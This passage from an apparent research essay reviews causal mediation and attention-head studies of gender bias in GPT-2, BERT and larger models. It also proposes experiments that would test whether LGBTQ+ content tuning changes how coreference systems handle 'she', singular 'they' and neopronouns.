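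A successful probe shows only that information is present in the encoder. To find out whether the system uses it, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, did this for gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of the replacement is the proportional change:

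Total effect = 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

They then measured how much of such an effect passes through a single component, such as an attention head, a part of the network that relates words to one another. To measure the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence but set the component to the value it has when the sentence says "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the component at its value for "nurse".

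Changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small GPT-2 had as much effect on WinoBias sentences as changing all 144. The first six heads selected were in two neighbouring layers. Vig and colleagues found similar but less clear patterns in BERT and two related models.

The same method could work on a coreference system. In place of the ratio, researchers would use the margin between the right and wrong names:

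M = s("she", right name) − s("she", wrong name)

Researchers would run the system on a passage about two women and on the same passage about two men, copy one component's values from the masculine run into the feminine run, and check whether M rises. The names in both passages would need the same number of word pieces so that the positions line up.

If the no-carry-over explanation is right, the components that content tuning alters most should have little effect on M. If the overwriting explanation is right, those components should affect M, but OntoNotes training should return them to roughly their earlier state.

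Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, came closest to this design. They debiased language models with CDA or dropout, fine-tuned them to detect toxic comments, and applied causal mediation analysis at each stage. The total effect of gender was 2.87 in the original model, 2.05 after CDA and 1.86 after dropout. After fine-tuning, it was 0.12 both without debiasing and with CDA, and 0.09 with dropout. The largest changes in individual neurons were in the first two layers.

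Jeoung and Diesner suggest that fine-tuning may itself reduce bias. But training a model to classify comments may also make it worse at predicting the next word, which would shrink the measured effect even if its gender associations had not weakened. For coreference, the margin M avoids this problem because it comes from the finished system's own scores.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ten larger models keep using the right pronoun for a person after a sentence about someone else. It tested three possible mechanisms: remembering which pronoun belongs to the person, repeating the latest pronoun, and following an occupational stereotype. Swapping parts of the models' internal states between sentences showed that all three could change the answer.

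A combination of the three mechanisms matched the models' pronoun probabilities with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. The first mechanism alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98, which makes this result less decisive. Switching off attention heads gave clearer evidence. In the smallest model, removing 11 selected heads lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points.

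Trinley and colleagues selected the heads with one set of 50 examples and tested them on another. A coreference study should do the same. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) ranks heads using WinoBias and also uses it as the main measure of bias. If the two steps share sentences, the results could exaggerate the benefit of switching off the top heads.

Probes and causal tests can agree. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared prompts written in styles associated with women and with men. A probe detected the style most easily at layer 5, and swapping internal states had the most effect in layers 0 to 7. But a change inside a model may have no immediate effect on its answers. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that further pretraining made a Llama 2 model attend more to words that reveal a person's gender, but its bias toward masculine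 translations fell markedly only after instruction tuning. In coreference, a similar result would mean that content tuning had added useful information to the encoder, but OntoNotes training did not train the system to use it.

### Singular "they" and neopronouns

GAP contains only masculine and feminine pronouns, so the 2022 coreference tests may have missed the pronouns that LGBTQ+ text could help with most. That year, Felkner and colleagues built a test of bias against queer people that does include "they" and the neopronouns "ey", "zie" and "sie", which are newer pronouns that some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they".

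The task that Trinley and colleagues studied leaves more room for improvement. Models are most accurate on it with "he", followed by "she", singular "they" and the neopronoun "xe". Ordinary text contains many examples of "she", but LGBTQ+ news and tweets may be among the few places where models often see "they" or "xe" used for a named person.

The seventh experiment would first check whether that is true. Counting neopronouns is easy, but "they" usually refers to a group, so annotators would have to read a random sample and mark the singular uses. Researchers would then test the systems on passages that differ only in the pronoun and any verbs that agree with it.

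Replacing "she" with "they" throughout GAP would not work because each passage names at least two people, and "they" could refer to both. Vig and colleagues had the same difficulty with "The accountant said that they", where the model might have used "they" for a group. The passages need wording that rules out the plural reading, and annotators should confirm that it does.

A model's vocabulary often splits neopronouns such as "xe" into several pieces, which is why Trinley and colleagues left them out. A coreference system that has rarely or never seen "xe" in OntoNotes may also fail to recognise it as a mention, so researchers should record wrong links and missing links separately. They could also mark the pronoun as a mention in advance, to test whether the system can then link it to the right person.

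Researchers would need fewer passages to detect a large effect. If the systems disagreed on 12% of passages, they would need about 380 passages to detect a five-point change in accuracy on one pronoun. Winogender has 240 sentences with "they", so even this test would require new material.

If content tuning improved "they" and "xe" but not "she", the missing-signal explanation would become much more convincing, because the same tuning would have worked where the text contained something new. This result would also show that gains from content tuning can persist through OntoNotes training. If the language model became better at predicting "they" and "xe" but the coreference system did not improve, the likely causes would be no carry-over and overwriting.

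### Results that would leave more than one explanation

A precisely measured effect of zero in the first experiment would be consistent with chance combined with missing signal, no carry-over or overwriting. The probes could narrow this down, but only if they measure the right ability. If a probe found no improvement with "she" after content tuning, the encoder might have learned nothing useful from the text, or the probe might have failed to detect what it learned. An improvement with "they" in the same encoder would make a failure of the probe less likely.

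If fine-tuning on ordinary text widened the gap as much as fine-tuning on LGBTQ+ text, the subject matter would not be the cause, but degradation and incomplete repair would both remain possible. Repeating the experiment with a gender-balanced OntoNotes could separate these two explanations. The extra gap should disappear if incomplete repair caused it, and remain if degradation caused it because feminine passages are harder. If the extra gap only shrank, both could be contributing.

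Several explanations may be true at once, and their effects may partly cancel out. Suppose further training of any kind widens the gap by 2 points and LGBTQ+ content narrows it by 1. The 2022 comparison would show the gap widening by 1 point, so the text would look harmful even though its content had helped. In a control model trained on ordinary news, the gap would widen by 2 points, and the 1-point difference between the models would reveal the benefit.

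The contrasting results for BERT-base and SpanBERT-large suggest that the explanation may also differ between models. Researchers should report results for each encoder as well as the average, because a benefit in one model and harm in another could cancel out and leave an average near zero.
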